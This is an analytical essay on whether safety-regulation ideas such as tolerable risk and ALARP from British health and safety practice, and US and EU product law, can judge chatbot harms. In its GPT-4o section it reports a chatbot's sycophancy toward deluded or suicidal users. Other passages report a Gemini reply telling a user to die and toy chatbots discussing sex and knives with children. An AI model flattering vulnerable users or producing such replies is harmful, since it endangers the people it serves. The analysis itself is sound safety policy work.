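# Tolerable-Risk Frameworks from Product Safety Applied to Conversational AI

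## What tolerable risk means and which chatbot harms are at issue

Tolerable risk is a term from safety regulation for a risk that people accept for the sake of a benefit, as long as someone controls and reviews it. Regulators developed the idea for nuclear power stations, chemical plants and household goods, and courts have their own ways of deciding how dangerous a useful product may be. Conversational AI, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, raises the same question. Hundreds of millions of people use it every week for ordinary tasks, while some families allege in court that it contributed to a death. Whether the older methods can help decide how much of that risk is tolerable depends on what the terms mean and what sort of product a chatbot is.

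### The vocabulary of risk

Safety bodies define "risk", "hazard" and "harm" in different ways, so the UK's product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety & Standards, keeps its own glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*. A common starting point is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that ISO and IEC, two international federations of standards bodies, published for the committees that write product standards.

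ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A gas cooker, for example, could cause a burn, a death or a wrecked kitchen. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the gas. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event such as a leak occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm, for instance by smelling the gas and opening a window. A cooker in an empty holiday home may be as likely to leak as any other, but it poses no risk to people because nobody is exposed. A valve that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out lowers the probability of harm. Every product has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after such safeguards.

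Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that a hazard kills or hurts one exposed person. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), published by Britain's regulator of industrial safety, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the average risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 in a million a year, and of dying by lightning at 1 in 10 million. Societal risk is the total harm across a population, or harm to many people in a single event, together with the public concern it causes. A risk too small to change anyone's behaviour can still cause many deaths if enough people are exposed to it. In a country of 55 million people, a risk of 1 in a million a year comes to 55 deaths a year, and a single explosion in a block of flats could account for several of them.

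An average also hides who bears the risk. Suppose one household in ten has an old cooker that is ten times as dangerous as everyone else's. If the average risk is 1 in a million, people in those households face a risk of about 5 in a million, and everyone else faces about 0.5 in a million.

### Safe, acceptable and tolerable

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe cooker may still kill someone. They call the everyday view, that a safe product cannot hurt anybody, a misunderstanding. They advise committees to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because buyers may take the word "safety" as a promise that they won't be hurt. Under the ISO/IEC definition, nobody can say whether a chatbot is safe without first deciding what risk from it is tolerable.

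HSE also distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. In response, HSE described an acceptable risk as one that people will take "pretty well as it is". Lightning is an example, since most people ignore the risk. A tolerable risk is one that people live with to secure a benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly and expecting it to be reduced further where possible. Road traffic is a fair example. It killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain when HSE was writing, and people went on driving, but few of them would have called the figure good enough.

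ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, though they also want the tolerable level reviewed as technology and knowledge improve. HSE distinguishes the two terms, which is more useful for chatbots because it attaches duties to "tolerable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, places tolerable risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable. According to the guidance, people who put up with a tolerable risk expect someone to assess it properly, use the results to choose the controls, keep the residual risk as low as reasonably practicable, and check periodically that it still is. Tolerability therefore depends on conduct as well as on the size of the risk, so the same chance of death might be tolerable from a company that measures and reduces it but not from one that does neither. HSE's 1988 document leaves the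 final judgement to the people who have to bear the risk, with the best technical advice available to them.

### A chatbot as a product

Unlike a cooker, which does one job, the same chatbot may draft a cover letter, explain a blood test and keep a lonely person company at night. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a Harvard economist studied ChatGPT users' conversations in 2025. According to the summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, 28.3% were for guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for finding information. Because no single purpose dominates, there is no single benefit to weigh against the risk.

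A chatbot's output also depends on the user. An inspector can test a cooker by lighting it, but testing a chatbot means choosing from a practically endless range of possible conversations, and one that runs for weeks may produce responses that a short test would not. More than half of ChatGPT's active adult users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, with Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic the most common. Testing a safeguard only in English would therefore leave out the main language of most users.

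Chatbots are also updated often, whereas a cooker stays much the same for as long as its owner keeps it. AI systems with frequently updated components can behave in new and unpredictable ways, as Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues point out in *Risk of What?* (2025), a paper by safety engineers, philosophers and others, mostly at the University of York. OpenAI made more than 20 announcements at one event on 29 September 2026, including a new model called GPT-6 Astra. By autumn, a rate of harm that researchers measured in spring may describe a version of the product that is no longer in use.

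At the same event OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure it repeated in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). ChatGPT had a little over 700 million in the summer of 2025. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Adding OpenAI's 1.2 billion to Google's 1 billion would not give the total number of users, since one figure is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both products.

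Even the ChatGPT figure may count some people more than once. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 study that it counted logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could appear twice. It is unclear whether the company still counts this way. Radar Digital, in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, found no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents, and no proof that OpenAI had manipulated the number. The number of users is the denominator of any rate of harm, so if the 1.2 billion represented 900 million people, every rate per person would be a third higher than the published figure implies.

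With enough users, a product can also pose a large societal risk even when the risk to each individual is low. As a hypothetical example, if a product with 1.2 billion users carried the same individual risk of death as domestic gas in HSE's table, 1 in a million a year, it would cause 1,200 deaths a year.

### Which harms count

Engineers have traditionally worried about physical harm to people, to property and, more recently, to the environment. Fearnley and colleagues attribute this focus to the machines in use when system safety became a widespread specialism, between the 1950s and the 1980s, in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those machines did fixed jobs by predictable rules, and they could crash or explode but could not converse with people. Governments and research institutes have since pressed for a much wider idea of AI safety that includes discrimination, misinformation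 and damage to democracy, which Fearnley and colleagues group as systemic harms.

Fearnley and colleagues argue against including systemic harms, which build up slowly and indirectly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so the usual techniques for identifying and estimating risks don't work well on them. They also argue that a discipline responsible for every undesirable outcome would lose any definite meaning. They borrow a journalist's comparison with the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm and would seem an odd choice for preventing discrimination as well. They would add only psychological harm to the traditional list. Their precedent is social media, where evidence of depression, disordered eating and other distress helped persuade legislators to act. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

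The paper defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration to the onset or worsening of a mental illness. It deliberately uses a low threshold to capture what users actually experience, and leaves it to risk assessment to determine how much harm makes a system unsafe. That is defensible, but it makes the assessment depend almost entirely on severity. With more than a billion users, some frustration is certain, and a count that combined it with psychosis would be useless to a regulator. The line between psychological and systemic harm is also less clear than the paper suggests. If chatbots made a great many people slightly lonelier, each person's loss would be psychological, but the total would closely resemble a systemic harm. Still, the physical and psychological categories are enough for the harms that people most often allege against chatbots.

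| Alleged harm | Physical or psychological | Place of the user's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Physical, often after psychological suffering | The user carries out the act, perhaps with a judgement that illness or distress has impaired |
| Delusions | Psychological | None needed for a false belief to take hold or deepen; any later act on it involves a decision |
| Emotional dependence | Psychological | The user chooses to return each time, though dependence weakens the choice |
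| Dangerous medical advice | Physical | The user follows the advice, or puts off seeing a doctor |
| Violence against others | Physical, to a third party | The user decides; the victim has no say |

One case can involve harms from several rows. In 2024 a mother in the United States sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, alleging that one had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. Fearnley and colleagues report her claim that he had become obsessed with the chatbot and that long daily conversations had isolated him and worsened his depression. The company expressed its condolences and denied the allegations. The lawsuit describes a psychological harm, dependence, leading to a physical one. A regulator who counted only deaths would miss the earlier stage, when a safeguard might still work.

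Delusions linked to chatbot use are sometimes called "AI psychosis". The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) describes psychologists pressing for safeguards for vulnerable users. The hazard is that a chatbot affirms a false belief that a friend or doctor might have questioned. The resulting harm can be serious even without physical injury.

Some psychological harm requires no decision by the user beyond opening the app. Fearnley and colleagues cite a user who asked Gemini a true-or-false question about American households and received a string of abuse that ended with an instruction to die. Any distress this caused came from reading the response.

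Chatbot advice about eating can be both bad medical advice and an encouragement to self-harm. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Google's Bard prompts about extreme thinness, and judged that the tools promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of them. The test showed that products already on the market could produce such advice. It didn't measure how often ordinary users receive it, because the testers chose prompts likely to draw out harmful answers, and the models are now long out of date.

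Violence differs somewhat from the other harms because the injured person may never have used a chatbot, and so may not have benefited from it or taken part in any of the choices.

### Why the transfer is in doubt

Four features of chatbots make it doubtful that methods built for cookers and power stations will carry over. One is that most of the physical harms in the table happen only if a person chooses to act, whereas a gas explosion does not depend on what the owner believes. ISO/IEC do expect designers to allow for misuse that is "readily predictable", but it is harder to say how far a suicide or an assault fits that description.

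Users also vary widely in how vulnerable they are. ISO/IEC define vulnerable consumers as those at greater risk because of factors such as age or physical or mental condition. For a chatbot, the gap between vulnerable and average users may be far wider than the tenfold gap between old and new cookers imagined above, and the company often does not know which users are vulnerable.

The benefits are many small conveniences and some substantial help. They are large in total but spread over perhaps a billion people, most of whom will never face the harm. HSE saw a similar pattern in dams, which put people living nearby at risk for the good of others further away.

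Finally, chatbot harms are hard to measure. Investigators can use physical evidence to trace a gas explosion to an appliance, but a suicide usually has several causes, and the conversation that might be relevant is in a private account. People outside the company also can't easily establish how many people were exposed or which version of the product they were using.

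## The ALARP principle and how it would apply to a chatbot

British safety regulators use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", to judge whether somebody in charge of a tolerable risk has done enough to reduce it. Courts and regulators developed it for mines, factories, chemical works and nuclear power stations, and it applies only partly to consumer products. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 protects workers and members of the public who may be endangered by other people's work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore pursues landlords who skip gas safety checks, but separate laws cover most of what people buy in shops. HSE also treats AI as a workplace matter, and the minutes of a January board meeting (HSE, 2026) refer to inspectors assessing how well risks are controlled where AI is in use. Applying ALARP to a chatbot that someone talks to at home would extend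 it well beyond the industrial settings it was developed for.

### From a coal mine to a national rule

The principle goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Mining law required the owner to keep roadways secure so far as was "reasonably practicable", and the judges had to decide what those words meant. In the passage that appears in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk and that the risk is insignificant in comparison.

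The owner also has to do this weighing before the accident, according to a line in Bampton's (2025) slides on ALARP. On that view, a chatbot company would be judged on what it could have known when it released a model, not on facts that emerged only later in a lawsuit.

The 1974 Act made this a general duty for employers, with the wording "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as interchangeable with ALARP. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* sets out the idea behind both, that those who create risks are responsible for managing them.

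The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) placed ALARP between two other tests in its 1988 document on nuclear power. An inspector first considers whether a risk is so great, or its outcome so unacceptable, that nobody should run it, and then whether it is so small that no further precaution is necessary. ALARP applies to the risks in between. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to all the hazards that the 1974 Act covers. That document is now in the National Archive, but HSE (2025) has promised to republish the framework as web pages without changing its principles.

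### Three regions and their limits

HSE draws risk as a triangle, with the greatest risks at the top. In the unacceptable region, the operator must change or stop an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the tolerable region below, the activity may continue as long as its risk is ALARP. At the bottom is the broadly acceptable region, where HSE would not usually ask for further precautions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable ones still applies.

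HSE suggests that an individual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for members of the public. For both groups, it suggests that a risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. In construction, for example, about 1 in 21,000 workers were killed in 1999/2000.

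The duty also continues after an employer meets a legal limit. In a statement on asbestos, HSE (2025) explained that employers must keep exposure as low as reasonably practicable even below the legal control limit, which it does not regard as a threshold for acceptable cancer risk.

These limits fit chatbots badly. HSE meant the figure of 1 in 10,000 for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", such as the neighbours of a chemical works. Chatbot users choose to use the product, at least at first, so the figure better suits a stranger whom a user attacks. HSE's main criterion for societal risk fits even worse. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if experts expect it more than once in 5,000 years, a figure that came from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island. The deaths that families attribute to chatbots happen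 one at a time and in different places, so they would never breach this criterion however many there were. Even a risk of 1 in a million would mean about 1,000 deaths if a billion people faced it.

A low average can hide higher risks for some people in established industries too. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE kept taking enforcement action because some landlords put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk by avoiding the cost of simple checks. HSE judged that public concern about this outweighed the low average risk.

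HSE also assesses risk to "hypothetical persons", types of people with a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, one might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, and another might be someone who eats a lot of the local food most affected by discharges. For a chatbot, they might be a 15-year-old who talks to a companion character for hours every night and an adult in a manic episode whose chatbot agrees with every plan. The assessed risk to either of them would be no lower if a billion other people used the chatbot for recipes.

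The framework combines three criteria that regulators have sometimes used alone:

- An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually in the form of an upper limit. It can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases.
- A utility criterion compares the cost of each precaution with its benefit. By itself it sets no ceiling on the risk that one person may have to bear.
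- A technology criterion demands state-of-the-art controls. HSE's example of where this leads is a furniture factory that has to be as clean as one making medicines.

HSE relies mainly on equity at the top of the triangle and on utility in the middle and at the bottom, with technology as a supplement throughout. A regulator applying the equity criterion would reject a chatbot that put some group of teenagers in serious danger, however much everyone else enjoyed it. It would use the utility criterion to decide whether a particular safeguard was worth its cost. It could use the technology criterion to compare one company's safeguards with the best available, but it would need common sense to avoid requiring every homework helper to have the staff of a crisis line.

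### Gross disproportion in money

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP the operator must take it unless the costs are grossly disproportionate, so a precaution can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. HSE illustrates the extremes. Spending £1 million to spare five members of staff bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, whereas the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people obviously would not. For cases in between, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives a formula. An operator need not take a precaution if

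costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor.

With a factor of 3, a company must spend up to £3 for each £1 of benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has never fixed the factor. In guidance for major chemical sites, since withdrawn, it assumed a minimum of 1 within the tolerable region and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10, with higher values for higher risks. It added that inspectors might raise the factor if hospitals, or many children or elderly people, were nearby. For broadly acceptable risks, the factor drops to zero as long as the operator follows good practice, although HSE still wanted operators to consider any obvious, cheap safety measures.

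Calculating the benefit requires a value of preventing a fatality. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, the figure the government then applied to road safety. This value reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, rather than the price of a life. If 100,000 people will pay an average of £10 each to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they will pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed that people would pay more to avoid them. By 2008 its general figure was about £1.65 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives the combined financial and human cost to society of each type of case, at 2024/25 values. HSE considers these estimates uncertain and recommends that analysts test how much their results depend on them.

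On the cost side, HSE counts only the costs that the operator cannot avoid, such as installing and running the safeguard, and ignores the operator's ability to pay. A start-up therefore couldn't reject a safeguard because it was short of money, although with fewer users it would prevent fewer deaths for the same spending. In 2001 HSE also refused to let operators deduct savings on insurance or civil damages from the cost. Its later guidance for chemical sites counted avoiding higher insurance premiums as a possible benefit of a precaution. That benefit could be large for a chatbot company facing lawsuits over deaths.

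Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an official review of British nuclear regulation, found the case law inconsistent. Early judgments required only disproportion, while later ones required gross disproportion. Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called the stricter phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the law. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, traces his remark to *Quantum v Baker*. The Taskforce recommended a test of plain proportionality.

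In response, the UK government promised to clarify the law and to consult on it in the summer of 2026. It also took over defining tolerable risk for the nuclear sector but left HSE's numerical boundaries unchanged for other sectors. By the end of September, some clarifications, including those on risk definitions, were more than 90 days late, according to Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

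The US nuclear regulator proposes to drop its similar standard, "as low as reasonably achievable", after 50 years. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), a radiation health physicist says the standard was a fair idea but had created ambiguity about what was reasonable. Applying ALARP to chatbots would create the same ambiguity.

### A crisis detector in numbers

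In this hypothetical example, a company is deciding whether to add a crisis detector to its chatbot. The detector would look for signs of suicidal thinking and change how the chatbot responds. All the figures are invented except the £2.5 million value of preventing a fatality, which is roughly HSE's 2008 figure adjusted for inflation.

The detector costs £60 million a year, and the company expects it to prevent eight deaths a year. The benefit is therefore £20 million, and the ratio of costs to benefits is 3. The detector would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But with a disproportion factor of 5, ALARP would require it, since the company would have to spend up to £100 million.

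That calculation leaves out the harm the detector causes. It will also react to people who are in no danger, such as a novelist, a trainee nurse or someone recently bereaved. If it makes the chatbot give only a telephone number and end the conversation, some people who are in danger may feel rejected and stop looking for help. If abrupt refusals lead to three deaths a year, the detector prevents a net five, the benefit falls to £12.5 million and the ratio rises to 4.8. ALARP would still narrowly require the detector.

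If there are also 10 million false alarms a year, and each causes upset or inconvenience worth 50p, users lose another £5 million. HSE counts only the operator's own expenses as costs, so this loss is subtracted from the benefit, which falls to £7.5 million. The ratio of costs to benefits is then 8, and the company may decline to install the detector. If the £5 million were added to the costs instead, the ratio would be 5.2.

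With a gentler design, the chatbot might keep talking, ask what is wrong and help the person reach someone. This design costs £70 million a year but leads to only one death and distress valued at £1 million.

| Hypothetical case | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented, less deaths caused | Upset from false alarms | Net benefit | Costs ÷ benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with no side effects | £60m | 8 | Not counted | £20m | 3.0 |
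| Abrupt refusals, deaths only | £60m | 5 | Not counted | £12.5m | 4.8 |
| Abrupt refusals, all harms | £60m | 5 | £5m | £7.5m | 8.0 |
| Gentler replies, all harms | £70m | 7 | £1m | £16.5m | 4.2 |

With a factor of 5, the company would have to install the gentler version even though it could refuse the cheaper original detector. The extra £10 million buys £9 million of additional benefit, which is much better value than the original detector offers.

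The choice of factor matters at least as much as these details. If the regulator looked at the average user and found a risk below 1 in a million, the factor would be 1 or less and the company could reject every version in the table. If the regulator looked at a suicidal teenager and chose a factor of 10, every version would pass the test. HSE prefers to assess the risk to hypothetical persons, which points towards the higher factor.

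The gross disproportion factor multiplies a safeguard's net benefit, so it cannot justify a safeguard that causes as many deaths as it prevents. It supports overspending on a precaution that works, but not favouring one that might do more harm than good, and nobody can yet be sure which kind abrupt refusals are. The same difficulty has arisen in nuclear engineering. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes British inspectors who questioned the position of a fuel pool in a proven reactor design. The alternatives included a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long, and some would have increased the risk. After much delay and expense, the original design was kept.

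### How well a chatbot meets ALARP's conditions

The calculation above assumed that one company controlled the risk, knew its options and could predict how many deaths each would prevent. It also left out good practice, which HSE uses to decide most cases.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has more control over its product than a cooker manufacturer has after a sale. It can change every copy overnight and, subject to privacy rules, read the conversations. It has less control when another business builds a companion app on its model, and almost none over a model it has released for anyone to download and alter.

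A chatbot company also does not control where its users go next. Making its chatbot more cautious may drive some of them to a riskier one, much as higher rail fares may push travellers into their cars. HSE would not expect a railway to allow for this when setting fares, because too many other things affect how people travel, but it considers the question a proper one for government. A chatbot company could probably make the same excuse. The result would be a gap like the one the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found in the defence and decommissioning sectors, where operators answer only for their own hazards, leaving nobody responsible for the total.

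HSE also limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable events and behaviour. A large chatbot company would still have to consider suicide, because with so many users it can be sure that some will confide in the chatbot during a crisis, even though it cannot say who.

The withdrawn guidance for chemical sites had operators answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A chatbot company could answer the first with crisis detection, age checks, parental controls, reminders to take a break, limits on what the chatbot remembers, or training that makes it less likely to agree with users. HSE commissioned one database of risk-reduction measures for chemical sites and another of their costs. A chatbot regulator would have to build both from scratch. The measures also interfere with one another, because changing a model's training affects all of its behaviour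 at once, unlike fitting a shut-off valve to a cooker.

The lack of recognised good practice for chatbots is a bigger gap. An inspector usually compares the operator's precautions with standards that HSE has recognised after discussion with employers, unions and others, so nobody has to calculate anything. Where a technology is too new to have such standards, as chatbots are, the operator should follow existing good practice as far as it goes and then weigh further measures from first principles. HSE warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is ALARP because a few employers have adopted it, so one company's parental controls would bind its competitors only after a regulator had recognised them.

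Standards can also become too demanding. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complains that each new reactor design raises expectations for the next without a clear link to increased risk. It cites an expensive filter system that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. New chatbot models arrive every few months, so expectations could rise much faster, or the consensus could be out of date before anyone writes it down.

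The hardest condition to meet is estimating how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A company could give the safeguard to a random half of its users and soon find out whether the chatbot gave them fewer dangerous replies. It would be much harder to find out whether fewer of them died, because the company never hears about most deaths, and eight fewer in a year would be undetectable within the ordinary variation among millions of people. HSE does not insist on numbers. Common sense is enough to require a cheap measure that reduces the risk significantly, or to reject a very expensive one that achieves little. HSE also does not accept uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. Companies could therefore apply ALARP today to many chatbot safeguards, such as displaying a helpline number. It is much less useful for safeguards that are expensive or may themselves do harm, because those decisions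 need figures.

### GPT-4o and the case for an older model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the standard model in ChatGPT for much of the following year. It tended to flatter users and agree with them. This sycophancy is a hazard if the user is deluded or suicidal. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the tendency much worse, and within days it restored an earlier version. The company explained in May that the way it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training had weakened existing checks on sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests included none specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway.

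The rollback was plainly reasonably practicable, since the danger was apparent and going back to an existing version required little sacrifice. The release is harder to defend, because *Edwards* requires the risk to be weighed against the sacrifice beforehand. A sycophancy test, or a few weeks' delay to look into the testers' doubts, would have been a small sacrifice for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

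OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. In the autumn it began switching some sensitive conversations to newer models, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. The company contests these allegations.

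Whether the risk of keeping GPT-4o in service for those six months was ALARP depends partly on whether a safer model was available. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had found fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about mental health. This evidence suggests that a safer model was available, although fewer undesirable replies do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

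HSE accepts that bringing an older plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, although partial upgrades or other measures may be. Switching sensitive conversations to a newer model looks very much like a partial upgrade. However, HSE makes this allowance because of the cost of rebuilding a plant, and OpenAI had already built and launched the replacement model.

A closer parallel is engineered stone, a worktop material whose dust can cause an incurable lung disease. According to HSE, low-silica alternatives of equivalent quality are available, "removing any justification for riskier practices". GPT-4o's users would have said that GPT-5 was not of equivalent quality. Some relied on the older model for creative work, many preferred its warmth, and some used it for company. These were real benefits, and as far as anyone knows, most of the people who enjoyed them came to no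 harm. Withdrawing the model suddenly could also hurt the users who were most attached to it. But part of what they valued may have been the hazard. People don't choose a worktop for its silica, whereas a chatbot's habit of always taking the user's side can make it both pleasant and dangerous.

It is doubtful whether ALARP counts the users' loss at all. The sacrifice in *Edwards* was the mine owner's, and HSE's rules on cost cover only what the operator has to pay. The Taskforce's proposed test would be more favourable to users because it would take into account whether a precaution might prevent "a desirable activity".

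Suppose a regulator did count users' loss from the older model's removal, and the model carried an extra risk of death of 4 in a million a year. At £2.5 million per fatality prevented, removing that risk would be worth £10 a year to each user. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company could justify keeping the model only if each user's loss exceeded £100 a year. That threshold isn't absurdly high, since people were paying about $20 a month for subscriptions that included the model. But the subscriptions included other things too, and a dependent user's willingness to pay is poor evidence of benefit.

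On balance, ALARP could justify a transition of several months, with a published end date, extra safeguards and no access for children. It could hardly justify keeping the model indefinitely unless the company could show that the safeguards had closed most of the safety gap. OpenAI's course was similar, except that users had six months of uncertainty and then two weeks' notice.

### ALARP in frontier AI safety cases

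*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes using ALARP in safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to argue only that a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, the argument starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service.

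One proposal uses ALARP to address a puzzle about extreme risks. If a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would appear to be infinite, and no risk assessment could ever approve the model. Under this proposal, the risk owner might still release it if the cost of reducing the risk further were grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This does not really solve the puzzle, because if the severity is infinite, so is the benefit of making the catastrophe slightly less likely, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. HSE's framework also has an unacceptable region for outcomes too extreme to permit at any probability, and a catastrophe on that scale would seem to belong there.

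The proposal suits ordinary chatbot harms better, because they are serious but finite. Feakins and colleagues point out that sycophancy could cause psychological harm, and that some existing safety cases miss it because they consider only catastrophes. They recommend a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and who has to deal with it. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on human ratings to make it less likely to help with weapons, and may then accept more sycophancy as a residual risk.

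That example leaves the decision with the developer, whereas HSE's 1988 document left the final judgement to the people who bear the risk. OpenAI made a comparable tradeoff with GPT-4o when it gave users' ratings more influence over training. A safety case of the kind Feakins and colleagues describe would have required the company to record the tradeoff before release, name whoever had accepted it, and keep reviewing it until the model was retired.

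## Which chatbot harms product safety law covers

ALARP is mainly a workplace rule, and other laws set the safety standards for products people use at home. The United States and the European Union each have a general statute on consumer products, and the EU has also passed one on AI. Each statute states its standard in a few words, such as "unreasonable risk" or "safe product", which officials and courts must then apply. Whether these standards cover chatbots depends on how they treat software, psychological harm, and harm that happens only because a user decides to act.

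### Unreasonable risk of injury

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury" from consumer products. The Act defines a risk of injury as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", but does not define "unreasonable". Before the CPSC can issue a mandatory safety rule, it must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce such a risk, that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough. These requirements are closer to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to ALARP's test of gross disproportion.

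The Act defines a consumer product as an "article", or part of one, for people to use at home, at school or in recreation. A teddy bear with a chatbot inside is plainly an article, but a chatbot on a website is much harder to fit into the definition. The argument over the CPSC's role has therefore been about toys.

On 15 January 2026, three Democratic senators, Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, wrote to the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman. The letter, which Klobuchar's office published, cited parents' Senate testimony about children who died after conversations with chatbots, and a test in which chatbots in toys discussed sexual topics and helped children find matches and knives. The senators asked what the CPSC had done to make AI toys safe, how many were in circulation, what independent testing they went through, and what further authority the agency needed from Congress.

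The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) replied on 13 February that it was neither equipped nor authorised to assess mental, emotional or psychological harm, according to the legal news site Conventus Law. Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman repeated this position three days later in a speech at the Toy Fair trade show (Feldman, 2026). He said that injury "has always meant physical injury" at the agency, and that a wider reading would risk exceeding the limits Congress had set. He also excluded physical harm not proximately caused by a product's "physical characteristics or operation". This exclusion matters more for chatbots than the one for psychological harm, because a suicide is a physical injury, but a conversation and a decision come between the product and the death.

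Feldman's position fairly describes the CPSC's past work, which has mostly dealt with hazards such as fire and choking. It is more doubtful as a reading of the Act, because "serious or frequent illness" does not obviously exclude mental illness. The word "operation" is also ambiguous, since a chatbot operates by talking. Still, a court might well reject a sudden expansion of the agency's role. Feldman asked for no new powers in the speech and called the existing ones sufficient for physical injuries from AI toys.

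Feldman added that the CPSC's injury data contained no evidence that AI in toys had hurt any child. But the agency's main surveillance system collects records from hospital emergency departments, so it would be unlikely to pick up psychological harm such as a child's growing dependence on a talking toy.

In the same speech, Feldman announced that the CPSC had withdrawn a method for valuing prevented deaths, which he said "double-counted children's lives" and departed from federal standards. He also called it "junk science" that exposed rules to legal challenge. The change could decide whether a rule passes. Suppose a safeguard for AI toys costs $80 million and prevents four children's deaths. At $13 million a death, roughly the figure that US federal departments use, the benefit is $52 million, which is less than the cost. If each child's death counts double, the benefit rises to $104 million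 and the safeguard passes. But giving some deaths more weight is not unusual in itself. HSE did it for cancer, and many parents would presumably pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves.

### The European "safe product"

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), has applied since 13 December 2024. It defines a safe product as one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Those risks must also be "considered acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection" of consumers' health and safety. Any other product is dangerous, and its manufacturer must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it and tell consumers and the authorities.

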